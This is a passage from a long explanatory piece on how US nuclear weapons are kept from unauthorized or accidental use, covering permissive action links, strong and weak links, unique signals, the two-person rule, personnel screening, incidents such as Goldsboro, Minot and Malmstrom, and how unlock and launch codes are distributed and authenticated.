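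PALs may also have contributed to the invention of public-key cryptography, which uses a pair of keys, one public and one that can stay private, and makes digital signatures possible. At a retirement colloquium for the Sandia cryptographer Gus Simmons, a former chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency said that Kennedy's 1962 order on locks had led the agency to invent the technique in the 1960s, and Simmons agreed. Matt Blaze, another computer security researcher, requested the order from the Kennedy Library, which sought the declassification of both the order and its supporting memo. Bellovin found nothing in them that clearly called for public-key cryptography. No known public-key system is secure with keys as short as a PAL code, and he found no sign that PALs in service use public-key cryptography, although engineers built a prototype that did in the late 1980s. He hypothesized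 that the agency may have come to digital signatures because officials wanted proof of who had sent an arming code.

### Locks on the aircraft and the missile

A PAL inside a warhead goes wherever the warhead goes, but it does not stop anyone from launching the missile that carries it. A launch without orders could start a war even if the warhead stayed locked, because the country under attack would have no way of knowing it was locked. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) therefore requires measures against deliberate unauthorized launch and release, as well as arming.

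Coded switch systems put a lock on the aircraft or missile. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of its nuclear safety manual, names two of them. The Positive Enable System requires a code before an intercontinental missile can launch, and the Code Enable System requires one before a crew can prearm bombs or cruise missiles. Prearming sets up a weapon so that releasing or launching it starts the sequence leading to detonation. The official definition of the Code Enable System refers to prearming, though published histories often describe the system as a lock on release.

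The aircraft version has much the same structure as Agnew's prototype. The crew enters a code made of letters at a controller in their compartment. Another unit compares it with stored codes, and if they match, a connecting box closes the circuits that prearm the weapons. The crew can also open those circuits again, which would matter if headquarters called off an attack while the bombers were in the air. Six random letters would give about 309 million possible codes, compared with a million for six digits. The official glossary does not give the code's actual length.

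A coded switch in the aircraft protects against misuse by the crew more than against theft, because a thief who removes the bomb leaves the switch behind. A PAL stays with the bomb and protects against both, provided it is locked. B-1 bombers on alert were among the aircraft that took off with their PALs already unlocked, because designers had left out the equipment for unlocking them from the cockpit, apparently to save money.

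The terms are easily confused. Officially, a "coded switch" can be any device in a nuclear weapon system that blocks arming or launch until it receives a code, including the one inside a PAL. The official definition of a PAL covers devices attached to a weapon system as well as those inside a warhead. A weapon that "has a PAL" may therefore have a lock that could be left behind if someone carried the warhead away.

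Both kinds of lock need regular work on their codes. Sandia Lab News reported that the current equipment for recoding, locking and unlocking weapons with PALs first came into operation in Europe in November 2001. Crews change the launch codes for intercontinental missiles once a year. This usually takes each missile wing about three weeks, with crews travelling long distances between sites, according to the trade publication Airforce Technology.

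## How does a weapon sense that it is being used as intended?

A coded lock opens for anyone who enters the right code, wherever the weapon is. US nuclear weapons also contain switches that respond to the weapon's motion, and others that respond only to an elaborate signal from someone who means to use the weapon. Engineers added these switches mainly to prevent accidents, though some also make a stolen weapon harder to use.

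### Sensing the flight

A missile's rocket accelerates the warhead for minutes, the warhead coasts in free fall, and then the air slows it sharply as it re-enters the atmosphere. A bomb separates from its aircraft and falls, often under a parachute, through steadily denser air. An environmental sensing device keeps a gap in the weapon's arming circuit and closes it only after detecting some of these events.

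Ordinary handling does not produce the sustained acceleration of a launch. A warhead that falls off a truck is jolted violently, but only for a fraction of a second. A warhead stolen without its missile would stay unarmed even if it received the right electrical signals. The thief would have to steal the launcher too, or take the warhead apart to bypass the switch.

The first nuclear weapons did not need such switches. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) explains that crews kept a capsule of nuclear material apart from the bomb and inserted it at the last moment, often in flight. When a bomber carrying a nuclear bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, the bomb could not cause a nuclear explosion because it was incomplete. As fear of a surprise attack grew, inserting the capsule became too slow, and the services wanted complete weapons that were ready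 to use. Switches then had to provide the safety that had come from keeping the parts separate.

Stevens helped Sandia add motion switches to missile warheads. In January 1958 he briefed an Air Force safety group on a warhead for the first American long-range missiles. Its designers thought it safe because it could not fire without two electrical signals that the missile would send only in flight. The group replied that anyone who knew the circuits and had a little equipment and time could set the warhead off, so guards were the main protection. Stevens's supervisor, Bob Peurifoy, immediately had him put a pair of motion switches, which Sandia was developing for a bomb, into the warhead's arming lines. By August 1959 the Air Force had kits for modifying its warheads.

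Peurifoy's aim was narrower than the group's warning, since he wanted to guard against mistakes by American troops who handled the warhead before it was on its missile. The director of the Livermore laboratory had once seen a technician probing a warhead's connector with an electrical meter, apparently without permission.

The Army objected that the switches might make warheads less reliable. Sandia had first planned for them to close during re-entry, and the Army feared they would interfere with its own arming equipment, which operated at that stage. Sandia turned the switches around so that they closed during launch instead. This kept them in the design but gave up some protection, because the gap in the circuit now closed soon after lift-off.

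### Goldsboro

The basic weakness of motion switches is that an accident can put a weapon through much the same motions as an attack. For example, a bomb falls whether it is released over a target or drops out of a disintegrating aircraft. Plummer and Greenwood counted 32 accidents involving US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, and found that accidents often mimicked delivery.

When a B-52 broke up and crashed at Goldsboro in January 1961, the bomb that came down by parachute went through much of its normal arming sequence. According to *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen*, the arming wires pulled out, a timer ran down, the contacts of a pressure switch closed and the batteries started up. But the arm/safe switch stayed at "safe", and the unit that stores energy for the detonators never charged.

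People still disagree about how close this came to a nuclear explosion. The alarming view comes from Parker Jones's 1969 review, which found that a single switch had prevented disaster. One of the bomb's other safety mechanisms had no effect in the air, and the break-up had defeated two more, according to The Commercial Dispatch's *Report U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013). Jones described the remaining switch as a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch", as quoted in Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013). He expected any B-52 that broke up in flight to release its bombs almost normally.

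The danger at Goldsboro was that the bomb's own firing system would set off the explosives around the core correctly, as it would in an attack. This is why the historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013), called it irrelevant to object that a crash could not have set off those explosives at exactly the same time, as a nuclear explosion requires. A better objection is that the last switch worked, although its poor record on other flights had worried Jones.

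The other bomb, which fell free and broke apart, makes the case harder to judge because searchers found its switch set to "arm". A declassified Sandia report, included in the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014), found that both bombs had been in the "safe" position and that the force of the crash had started mechanical actions inside them. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the impact had probably turned the indicator to "arm", and damage to the contacts made the switch ineffective. CNN's *Newly declassified report details how two nuclear bombs nearly detonated in North Carolina* (2014) quoted an archive headline that described a bomb as "virtually 'armed'" when it hit the ground. If the headline refers to this bomb, it describes the switch's setting fairly, but the switch could not have passed current.

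One bomb therefore failed to explode because a safeguard worked, and the other because the crash that turned its switch on also happened to break the switch.

The official account says only that no explosion occurred, and classification rules kept Stevens from adding details about the bombs' condition. He did say that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made this type of bomb respond better to such a crash. The kits were available, but the Air Force had not yet installed them. After the crash, it took these bombs off alert and kept them in storage until the kits were installed. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking whether weapons received such safety improvements on time.

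### One in a billion and one in a million

For years the military required that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation stay below one in a million, without saying what period or how many weapons the limit covered. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that dealt with the weapons laboratories for the Defense Department, saw in 1967 that if the limit applied to each weapon and the country had about 10,000, the national risk could be as high as one in a hundred.

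Walske issued new limits on 14 March 1968, and Stevens reproduced the text. They apply to a warhead that has received no signals except those for monitoring and control:

| Situation | Highest permitted chance of a premature nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Before launch, in normal storage and operation | 1 in 1 billion per warhead lifetime |
| Before launch, in an accident | 1 in 1 million per warhead exposure or accident |
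| After launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |

For 10,000 weapons, the first limit brings the national risk from everyday operations down to about one in 100,000.

Walske understood from the laboratories that the standards would not make weapons slower or more expensive to develop. But nobody had a convincing way to show that a weapon met them. Contractors diagrammed everything that might go wrong and calculated chances as small as one in 100 billion, without data to support these figures. Sandia's engineers tried the method on an imaginary electric stove, whose switches resembled those of an early nuclear weapon. Even this simple circuit had far too many possible failure paths for anyone to examine.

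Analysts had also wrongly assumed that fire would melt solder and break circuits, disabling the weapon. From 1969 to 1972, Sandia heated the plastics that insulated the wiring and circuit boards in its weapons, and found that every plastic it tested for encasing the boards could char and conduct electricity. A fire could therefore create new connections in unpredictable places. One new weapon, a version of the Walleye glide bomb, was already in production with this flaw. Sandia had production stopped, recalled the finished units and added fuses.

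### Strong links and weak links

In 1969 Sandia's engineers stopped trying to predict how a whole weapon would behave in a fire. They decided to put the few parts essential for a nuclear detonation inside a barrier and to design only the space inside it, which they call the exclusion region, to behave predictably. Stray energy should not reach those parts, however badly the rest of the weapon fails.

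A perfect barrier would make the weapon useless, because energy has to get in when the crew intends to fire. The barrier therefore has a gate called a strong link, a rugged mechanical device that blocks the energy until it receives one specific input. It has to keep blocking through shock, crushing and heat.

No gate can survive every fire, so designers add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails under fairly low heat or stress. The weak link is often the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators. In a jet fuel fire, materials in the capacitor melt and ruin it while the strong link is still intact, so the weapon can no longer fire by the time the barrier gives way. At Goldsboro, damage to the second bomb's switch happened to have a similar effect.

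This works only if the weak link fails first. Designers try to put it next to the strong link so that both get equally hot, but Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that the earliest versions did not always place them together. A hot spot in the wrong place could have damaged the strong link while the weak link still worked. The basic approach has lasted, however. Donnell's *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (2011) still presented isolation as a design principle of what Sandia calls "assured safety".

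### A signal that accidents are unlikely to produce

Early safety switches ran on an aircraft's ordinary 28-volt supply, which was a poor choice because a damaged aircraft has many live wires at that voltage. A strong link instead requires a unique signal, a fixed sequence of two kinds of event, A and B.

*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) compares the signal to a maze with two choices at each step. Each correct event moves the mechanism forward one step. In the standard design, a single wrong event locks it in a safe position, and no further signals can move it. The usual sequence has 24 events, which gives 2^24, or about 16.8 million, possible patterns.

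If an accident produced As and Bs at random in equal numbers, the chance of matching the pattern would be one in 16.8 million. But accidents are not necessarily random. A broken circuit may produce mostly As, for example. If each event has a chance *p* of being an A, and the pattern contains *k* As, the chance of a match is:

*p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(24 − *k*)

This probability is highest when *p* equals *k*/24. For a pattern of 23 As followed by one B, an accident that produced As 23 times out of 24 would have about a one in 64 chance of matching it. An alternating pattern would be worse, because a loose live wire swinging between two contacts could produce it exactly. Spray and Cooper therefore recommend equal numbers of As and Bs. With 12 of each, any tendency to favour one kind of event makes a match less likely, so the chance of a match in this type of accident is at most one in 16.8 million.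 They also call for balance among pairs of events and rule out long runs, repetition and symmetry.

These rules cannot exclude every regularity, and the choice of 24 was partly engineering judgement. Spray and Cooper allowed for unknown weaknesses that might make a match 100 to 1,000 times more likely. Even at 1,000 times, the chance would be about one in 17,000. The design target for a complete safety subsystem, including its hardware, was a failure rate of less than one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. An accidental match should therefore not be the main danger.

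The main benefit is that the wiring and electronics between the cockpit and the bomb do not have to be accident-proof, because however they fail, they are very unlikely to generate a pattern they do not contain. This holds only if the equipment passes on one event at a time and does not store the pattern.

Keyboards broke this rule because some crews entered a longer signal of 47 events by typing only eight characters, which a device further down the line expanded into the full pattern. The longer signal was for a strong link that could be reset after a wrong event, so that a crew could reverse the process if headquarters called off the attack. Resetting gave a fault more chances to produce the pattern by accident, and designers assumed that a fault might keep generating events for 30 days.

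Spray and Cooper objected that the keyboard removed most of this protection. A signal of 47 events has about 141 trillion possible patterns, but eight characters from a set of 16 have only 4.3 billion combinations, about 33,000 times fewer. Most of the wrong patterns, which would have locked the strong link safely, could no longer occur. The expanding device was often near the weapon and already held information about the pattern, so an electrical fault needed to supply much less information to produce the correct signal.

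A keyboard with only an A key and a B key would avoid these problems, but people would make too many mistakes typing 24 letters. Spray and Cooper recommended storing the pattern on a separate object, such as a plug-in memory key or a bar code. The crew would keep that object away from the device that reads it until they intended to use the weapon.

### Intent and flight

A weapon's two strong links, one for human intent and one for flight, guard against different accidents. The intent link helps if a bomber breaks up, because its bombs may fall much as they would in an attack, but nobody has sent the intent signal. If a crew sends that signal and then crashes on the runway, the flight link still guards against an accident because the bombs have not fallen.

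The two links also need different patterns. If they shared one, a false signal that opened the first link could also open the second through a single stray connection. Even partly similar patterns are risky, because an accident that produced one would be more likely to produce the other.

Once someone inserts the intent signal, only the flight link still protects the weapon against accidental detonation. The timing of the signal therefore matters, and it caused trouble with the first bomb to have the new safety hardware, a version of the B61. NATO's ageing F-4 aircraft could not send the intent signal in flight, so the Air Force chose to have crews bypass the intent link when they loaded the bombs. This left bombs on alert with one of their two main safety features disabled. The Air Force faced the always/never dilemma again, and it reduced safety in peacetime to make sure that the bombs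 would work in war. Stevens argued that the loading crew should instead send the signal as late as possible, when they entered the PAL code.

### How shared causes change the odds

According to the physicist Sidney Drell, analysis and tests gave confidence that a single strong link had less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing to isolate the warhead. Two strong links would then meet the requirement of one in a million only if their failures were independent.

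Suppose that each link fails with probability *p*, and that a fraction *b* of those failures have a cause that defeats both links at once. The chance that both fail is then approximately:

*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. The shares in the table are illustrations, not measurements from real weapons.

| Chance that each link fails | Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both fail |
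|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 51 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 5 in a million |

If just one failure in 20 has a shared cause, the chance that both links fail is about 5 in 100,000, roughly fifty times worse than the requirement. Making each link ten times more reliable then reduces that chance only about tenfold, instead of the hundredfold expected if the links failed independently. Once the links are reliable enough, removing shared causes does more good than improving them further.

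One event can easily defeat several safeguards, as at Goldsboro, where the same break-up disabled two. Designers try to prevent this by using two different kinds of mechanism. Ideally, each strong link would also have its own weak link. Plummer and Greenwood wrote that this is "not always done", because weapons have little spare room and suitable weak links are hard to find. The oldest weapons still in service in 1998 had no strong links of this kind.

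### What the Drell panel found

In 1990 Drell led a panel that reviewed nuclear weapon safety for the House Armed Services Committee. One of its main findings concerned the danger that fire or impact can set off a weapon's conventional explosives directly. Strong links cannot prevent this, because no current needs to pass through the firing circuit. After a mid-air collision over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, the explosives in two bombs went off when the bombs hit the ground, scattering radioactive material.

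Designers have to make sure that such an explosion does not start a significant nuclear reaction. The US standard requires the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT to be less than one in a million if the explosives go off at a single point. Designers relied partly on computer models to judge whether weapons met such standards.

The older models were two-dimensional. By 1990 computers were fast enough for three-dimensional models, which showed that designers had dangerously underestimated the risk that an accidental explosion would scatter plutonium or even produce a nuclear yield. Better calculations revealed this mistake without any accident or change to the weapons.

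The main remedy for this problem was a less sensitive explosive that may burn in a fire but is extremely unlikely to detonate. A group from Sandia and Los Alamos had recommended it for a new bomb in 1972, but many weapons still lacked it when the panel reported. Those weapons could be dangerous in a crash however good their strong-link switches were.

### Accidents and adversaries

The safety figures do not apply to someone who is trying to set off the weapon. The unique signal is usually unclassified, and a person who knows it and can reach the input can send it correctly on the first try. A weak link fails when the weapon burns, but an intruder has no reason to set the weapon on fire. Spray and Cooper recommended seals and other features to keep people from inserting the signal by mistake, and noted that these were meant to stop a "friendly fiddler", not a determined adversary.

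Sandia has deliberately kept safety devices separate from coded locks, both in the weapon and in its own organization. Stevens explained that the two should open at different times. A crew needs to open the coded lock soon after receiving a valid order, so that the weapon is ready. The safety devices should stay shut for as long as possible, ideally until the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target. If one device did both jobs, opening it early would leave the weapon less protected in a crash, and opening it late would leave less time to fix a problem with the code.

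## What does a two-person rule add to a lock?

A coded lock does not stop an officer who has the code, or a technician whose job is to open and work on the weapon. The two-person rule is meant to restrain these people by giving each a partner who can notice a wrong act and try to stop it.

### What the rule requires

The U.S. Air Force (2020) calls the rule the "two-person concept" and says its purpose is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for someone alone to do anything incorrect or unauthorized to a nuclear weapon, its delivery system or a critical component. In the 2013 version, quoted in The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, the purpose was to "make sure that a lone individual cannot" do so. The newer wording is more realistic, because a partner may be too slow or too weak to stop a determined colleague.

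The two-person rule requires both people to have passed a reliability screening, completed surety training, and learned the task well enough to spot a wrong step promptly. Two people who hold only interim certification may not form a pair. The guard who controls the entrance does not count as a partner for anyone inside. An unqualified visitor, such as a specialist who has to do one job, needs an escort of two qualified people.

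The Air Force marks the areas where the two-person rule applies as "no-lone zones". A violation occurs when one person there has had the opportunity to tamper, even if they touched nothing. Partners may briefly lose sight of each other if constant watching would be unsafe or physically impossible.

The U.S. Air Force also bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from these two-person teams. Sigma 14 is the Department of Energy's category for information about how someone might defeat a weapon's use controls, so the people who know most about the locks' weaknesses cannot serve on a team trusted with the weapon.

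In some places a two-person rule cannot work, and the lock has to prevent unauthorized use without it. The pilot of a single-seat aircraft, for example, has no partner after take-off, but is still restrained by a PAL that stays locked until headquarters sends the code.

### Borrowed from the banks?

Businesses that handled gold and cash used the two-person rule long before the nuclear age. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a literature review for Sandia, traces it back to at least 1855, when a British railway company sent gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks. The company kept the keys apart so that nobody on the train could open the safes, but thieves copied both keys with the help of railway employees and stole the gold.

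In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised that two people should be present whenever staff opened or closed a vault. The committee was at least as worried about lawsuits as about theft, because a company with two witnesses could more easily show that it had not been negligent. By 1914 one company had told the US Supreme Court that its safe deposit boxes needed two keys, one held by the customer and one by the company.

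The earliest nuclear document Pedersen found was Kennedy's June 1962 order on permissive links. That order is mainly about locks and contains little about pairs of people, so the military may well have used the two-person rule before then. Pedersen suggested that other industries had copied the banks, but he found no records of this.

### How a Minuteman crew launches

The Minuteman is the US land-based intercontinental missile, and a crew of two officers controls a group of them from an underground launch centre. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at Delta One, a former launch centre that is now a historic site:

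1. An alarm sounds and a coded message comes over the speaker. Both officers check that it is genuine.
2. They unlock a small red safe and take out two launch keys, one each.
3. They put the keys into their own consoles and strap themselves into their chairs. The commander reads out the codes, and the deputy checks and repeats them.
4. They turn their keys in unison. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both.
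5. The missiles wait for a second "vote" from another launch centre or an airborne command post.

According to Wiese in *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the missile wing in Wyoming, a crew using newer equipment must turn one key and three other switches at the same moment. This takes more hands than one person has, so the equipment does not rely on distance.

For most of a shift, only one of the two officers needs to be awake. In the mid-1970s the Air Force shortened shifts from 36 hours to 24 and let one officer sleep in the launch centre, which cut the number of crew members by a third, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*. The Air Force also modified the equipment to prevent a launch by one person. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) still allow one officer to sleep, but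 require both to be awake when the risk is higher, such as when the container of sealed authenticators is unlocked, the blast door is not secured, or most kinds of visitor are present.

The safety rules suggest that one crew's launch command can eventually take effect if nobody cancels it, although an officer quoted by Wiese said that one crew "can't launch by themselves". The rules set a "one-vote timer" of at least 30 minutes, which gives other launch centres time to notice a single launch command and cancel it. This timer would be unnecessary if a single vote could never take effect. The likely reason for letting one crew launch is the always/never dilemma, since an attack might leave only one crew alive to carry out a valid order.

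Other crews protect the missiles from a rogue crew partly because they can cancel a launch, and not only because their consent is needed. They can cancel it only if they are monitoring the missile, so the U.S. Air Force normally requires at least two launch centres to monitor each missile and be able to cancel a launch. If one centre could launch a missile and no other could stop it, technicians must lock the missile's safety switch by hand or pin the missile safe.

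Requiring a second person, like adding a second safeguard to a warhead, makes a valid order more likely to fail. If each officer is unable or unwilling to act once in 100 times, a two-person crew fails about twice in 100. The Minuteman system makes up for this by having more crews than it needs. A squadron normally has five launch centres, and votes from any two are enough to launch. If the crews failed independently, fewer than two would respond in only about one case in 1.3 million. Other crews can also override one that tries to block an authorized launch.

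### Why pairs are rarely a million to one

If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting wrongly on a given occasion, the chance that both do is one in a million, but, as with two strong links, only if they err independently. Otherwise, it depends on the chance that the partner goes along once the first person has gone wrong, which may be much higher than 1 in 1,000. The values below are illustrations, since nobody has published a measured rate for launch crews.

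| Chance that the partner goes along | Chance that both act wrongly |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |

If the partner goes along with a wrong action half the time, the second person only halves the risk. A partner might do so for ordinary reasons. One officer commands the other, so the deputy may defer to the superior's rank and experience. Both learned from the same instructors, so they may misread a procedure in the same way. Both may be tired, frightened or under pressure to finish.

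The rule works best against one person who is careless, unstable or disloyal, because the partner usually has no reason to join in. It offers little protection against two people who have agreed to act together, although other crews also vote, so a conspiracy would have to include more people or go unnoticed. The rule also fails if both people believe the same false order. A forged message with the right authentication code would look genuine to both officers and to the second crew, so adding more people who check the same code would hardly help.

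Coercion can defeat a pair too. Pedersen described the 1983 robbery of a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, where two guards each knew part of the vault combination. An insider told the robbers which guards to threaten. Both men gave in after the robbers poured a flammable liquid over them, and the gang took about £26 million in gold and other valuables. In 2004 robbers in Northern Ireland threatened the families of two bank employees who held vault keys and took £26.5 million. Pedersen found no early guidance that addressed such threats. Employers had looked for honest staff, but an honest person with a family may be easier to coerce.

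Some measures make partners more independent. The International Atomic Energy Agency advises changing the pairings to prevent complacency. Another measure is to have the second person repeat the work instead of approving it. Bellovin, the computer scientist who studied PALs, helped design a system in which two computer administrators each had to make the same change separately before it took effect. When test users tried to plant backdoors, no two chose the same method, so the system caught them all. Two administrators who colluded could still have made matching changes. Missile crews repeat the work in part, since both officers have to authenticate the order, but they do so side by side.

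### Screening the people

The military set up the Personnel Reliability Program in the early 1960s to check that people with nuclear duties are reliable. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, since updated several times) requires a certifying official to review each candidate's background and to keep evaluating that person for as long as they have nuclear duties. Members must let officials see medical, police and credit records, among others, and must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. Everyone in the programme is subject to drug tests, and some people in command-and-control posts face random polygraph examinations, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

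The screening serves both sides of the always/never dilemma. Wiese wrote that it weeds out both people who might launch without an order and people who might refuse to turn their keys when ordered.

The programme covered about 66,500 people in 1990, according to *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. It permanently removed fewer than 4 percent of them a year, for reasons including drug abuse, negligence, serious crimes and poor health. At 4 percent, and if partners' problems were unrelated, about one pair in 625 would have contained two people whom the programme would remove within a year. This is not an estimate of the risk of a wrongful launch, because most of those people would never have misused a weapon. The removals do show that entry screening missed or could not foresee many problems, and that continuing evaluation mattered.

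That evaluation relied partly on reports from colleagues, but a Pentagon official told GAO that these rarely alerted supervisors to a problem. In one case that the Navy reported in 1991, a serviceman killed himself on guard duty after colleagues took his talk of suicide as a joke. In another, colleagues knew that a man carried an unauthorized handgun, drank heavily and talked about having no problem with killing. Nobody told the programme's supervisors, and he killed three people and then himself. The two-person rule also depends on people being willing to act against a colleague, although neither case involved the misuse of a nuclear weapon. The Defense Department responded by drafting an explicit duty to report.

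By the end of 2016 the programme had shrunk to 10,603 people, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017). Another 36,464 came under separate Air Force standards for armed security forces, so part of the fall since 1990 reflects a change in how the military counts them.

### The Minot flight and the cheating at Malmstrom

On 29 August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 with cruise missiles, not realizing that six of them carried nuclear warheads. The bomber stood on the airfield overnight and flew to Louisiana the next day, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the mistake. The following January the Air Force issued a substantially revised, 153-page instruction on handling nuclear weapons, which it expected to correct shortcomings in oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lesson Learned*.

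Several teams handled the missiles in turn and should have checked them, but people relied on work that they assumed others had done. In terms of the calculation above, once the first team had made its mistake, the later ones were very likely to repeat it. Nobody had a reason to apply the two-person rule either, because people enforce it around items they know to be nuclear, and everyone believed that the missiles were harmless.

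In the other case, the Air Force announced in January 2014 that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a monthly test of their knowledge of the missile system. It first implicated 34 officers, but by the end of the month the number had risen to 92, about half of the base's launch officers. Some had shared or received answers, while others had known about it and said nothing. Investigators found the cheating during an inquiry into illegal drugs, not because a colleague had reported it.

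The Air Force had screened these officers for reliability and trained them to watch each other, yet many of them tolerated the same cheating. The Secretary of the Air Force partly blamed pressure to get perfect scores, which all the crews felt. An officer who would overlook cheating on a test might well stop an unauthorized missile launch.

Later in 2014, two official reviews examined the nuclear forces after a series of incidents. According to GAO, they found that the reliability programmes had become too complex and that frequent, intrusive inspections left units more focused on passing inspections than on making sure people were reliable. Inspectors have since spent less time auditing records and more time asking people what they know and how they would handle particular situations.

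## Who holds the unlock codes, and how are they protected?

A crew with a valid order cannot use a locked weapon until it receives the unlock code, so the code has to survive an attack as well as stay secret. Don Cotter, who had helped introduce the first locks, wrote in 1987 that distributing codes too widely could weaken control, while keeping them at too few locations could mean losing them in an enemy attack. Each extra copy is another that a thief or disloyal officer could find. In the worst case, which strategists call a decapitation attack, an enemy destroys the headquarters that hold the codes, and nobody can fire the weapons that survive.

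### Who has copies of the codes?

Officials have published little about where PAL codes are kept. According to Bellovin, they are fairly widely distributed in encrypted form, including to Air Force bases. A base can store an encrypted copy fairly safely because nobody there can read it without a key. Bellovin suggested, though he had no document confirming it, that the order to use the weapons might carry that key. Staff could then send out long lists of codes in peacetime, and only a short message would have to get through in a war.

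More is public about the Minuteman missiles. According to Wiese, the codes that enable and launch them come from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes codes for the US government, and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Park's *The Code to Nuclear Security* describes how a unit at Malmstrom Air Force Base, called the codes flight, receives the codes from Strategic Command and makes sure they are correctly inserted at the launch centres and silos. The unit also handles the inhibit codes that other crews can send to stop a launch. Some codes are stored in a physical object rather than a digital file, and some of the equipment dates from the 1960s.

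Under the 1996 Department of Defense manual, the US unit guarding a nuclear weapon hands it over to an allied NATO crew only after valid orders have come through two separate chains of command. NATO commanders send an order to the allied unit that would deliver the weapon, and American commanders send one to the US unit that guards it.

Anderson (2020) explained in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook, that if every weapon had the same code, a technician who learned it while changing one battery could unlock them all. A separate code for each weapon, however, would bring back the problem of long lists. One answer is to give each small batch of weapons its own code, all derived from a single master code. The calculation must be one-way, so that a technician who knows one batch's code cannot work out the master code.

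A computer could, for example, apply a one-way function to the master code and a batch's serial number to produce that batch's code. Anyone with the master code could repeat the calculation for every batch, while someone with only a batch's code would have to try possible master codes one by one. The master code would therefore have to be much longer than a PAL code.

### Replacing and destroying codes

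Regular rekeying limits how long a stolen code remains useful. The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1997) applied the same idea to code material in general, including authenticators, on paper and tape. Only the NSA and the services' own cryptologic units could produce codes. Users normally received no more than a month's supply, at most ten working days before it took effect. Aircrews had to destroy each piece within 12 hours of its replacement if they had the means. A thief who robbed one user would therefore usually get only a few weeks' worth of codes.

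The same rules required an emergency plan, divided into task cards so each person would know what to do. PAL codes are reportedly among the first things an Air Force base must destroy if an enemy is about to overrun it. This helps keep the enemy from using captured weapons, but it may also leave the base's own crews unable to unlock them. A commander who destroys the codes too early therefore sacrifices "always" (the weapons work when their use is authorized) for "never" (they are not used without authorization).

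Electronic codes can be hard to destroy. Anderson described a control device for airborne command posts that was designed to blow itself up if someone tampered with it. Tests showed that chip fragments a millimetre across survived the explosion. Programmers then rewrote the software to store each key in two parts, more than a millimetre apart, so that no fragment of that size would contain both.

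Another approach is to have the weapon generate a secret that no person ever holds. *Scientist develops uncrackable code for nuclear weapons* (2014) reported on a proposal by Mark Hart, an engineer at the Livermore laboratory, to derive numbers from the weapon's own fluctuating radiation. Nobody could leak or sell these numbers. But a crew would presumably still need a way to show the weapon that its order was valid, so the method would not fully solve the custody problem.

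### Checking an order against a sealed card

Before a crew unlocks anything, they have to know that the order is genuine. In outline, a Minuteman crew checks it as follows:

1. A coded message arrives, and both officers copy it down.
2. They open a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of the locks.
3. They take out the sealed authenticator and break it open.
4. They compare the code inside with the code in the message.
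5. If the codes match and both officers agree that the order is valid, they go on to the launch procedure.

An officer who read the code in advance could use it to make a forged order look genuine. The seal shows if anyone has read the card, and the two locks keep either officer from reaching it alone. Anti-submarine aircraft reportedly had a similar arrangement. The navigator and the co-pilot each had a padlock on a box with two cards in separate compartments. They snapped the cards in half to get at the paper inside, and both wrote down and checked the incoming message.

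Anderson used a small example to show how hard it would be to forge an order without seeing the card. A commander sends a three-digit number, where an even number means "attack Russia" and an odd one means "attack China". Every genuine message leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337, so the genuine messages are 12, 349 and 686. An enemy who knows the system but not the secret remainder has about a 1 in 337 chance of sending a valid order.

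However, an enemy who intercepts a genuine "12" can add 337 and send "349", which redirects the attack from Russia to China. This always works, even though the enemy never learns how the secrets were chosen. One remedy is to give each instruction its own secret remainder, so that seeing one valid order doesn't help the enemy forge the other. Real systems are far more complex, and public descriptions do not cover how the code in an actual launch message relates to its content.

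Another limitation of sealed cards is that a crew member who has seen the code on one could send a convincing false order to any other crew with the same code. Simmons (1990) pointed out the general problem in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*. When a sender and a receiver have the same secret key, each has to trust the other completely, because either can do whatever the other can.

### The President's card

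The President carries a different card, nicknamed "the biscuit". It is about the size of a credit card and has an opaque cover that snaps open. The NSA generates the card's codes daily and also sends them to the Pentagon and Strategic Command. To order an attack, the President contacts a command centre at the Pentagon and reads out letters from the card, and an officer confirms whether they are correct.

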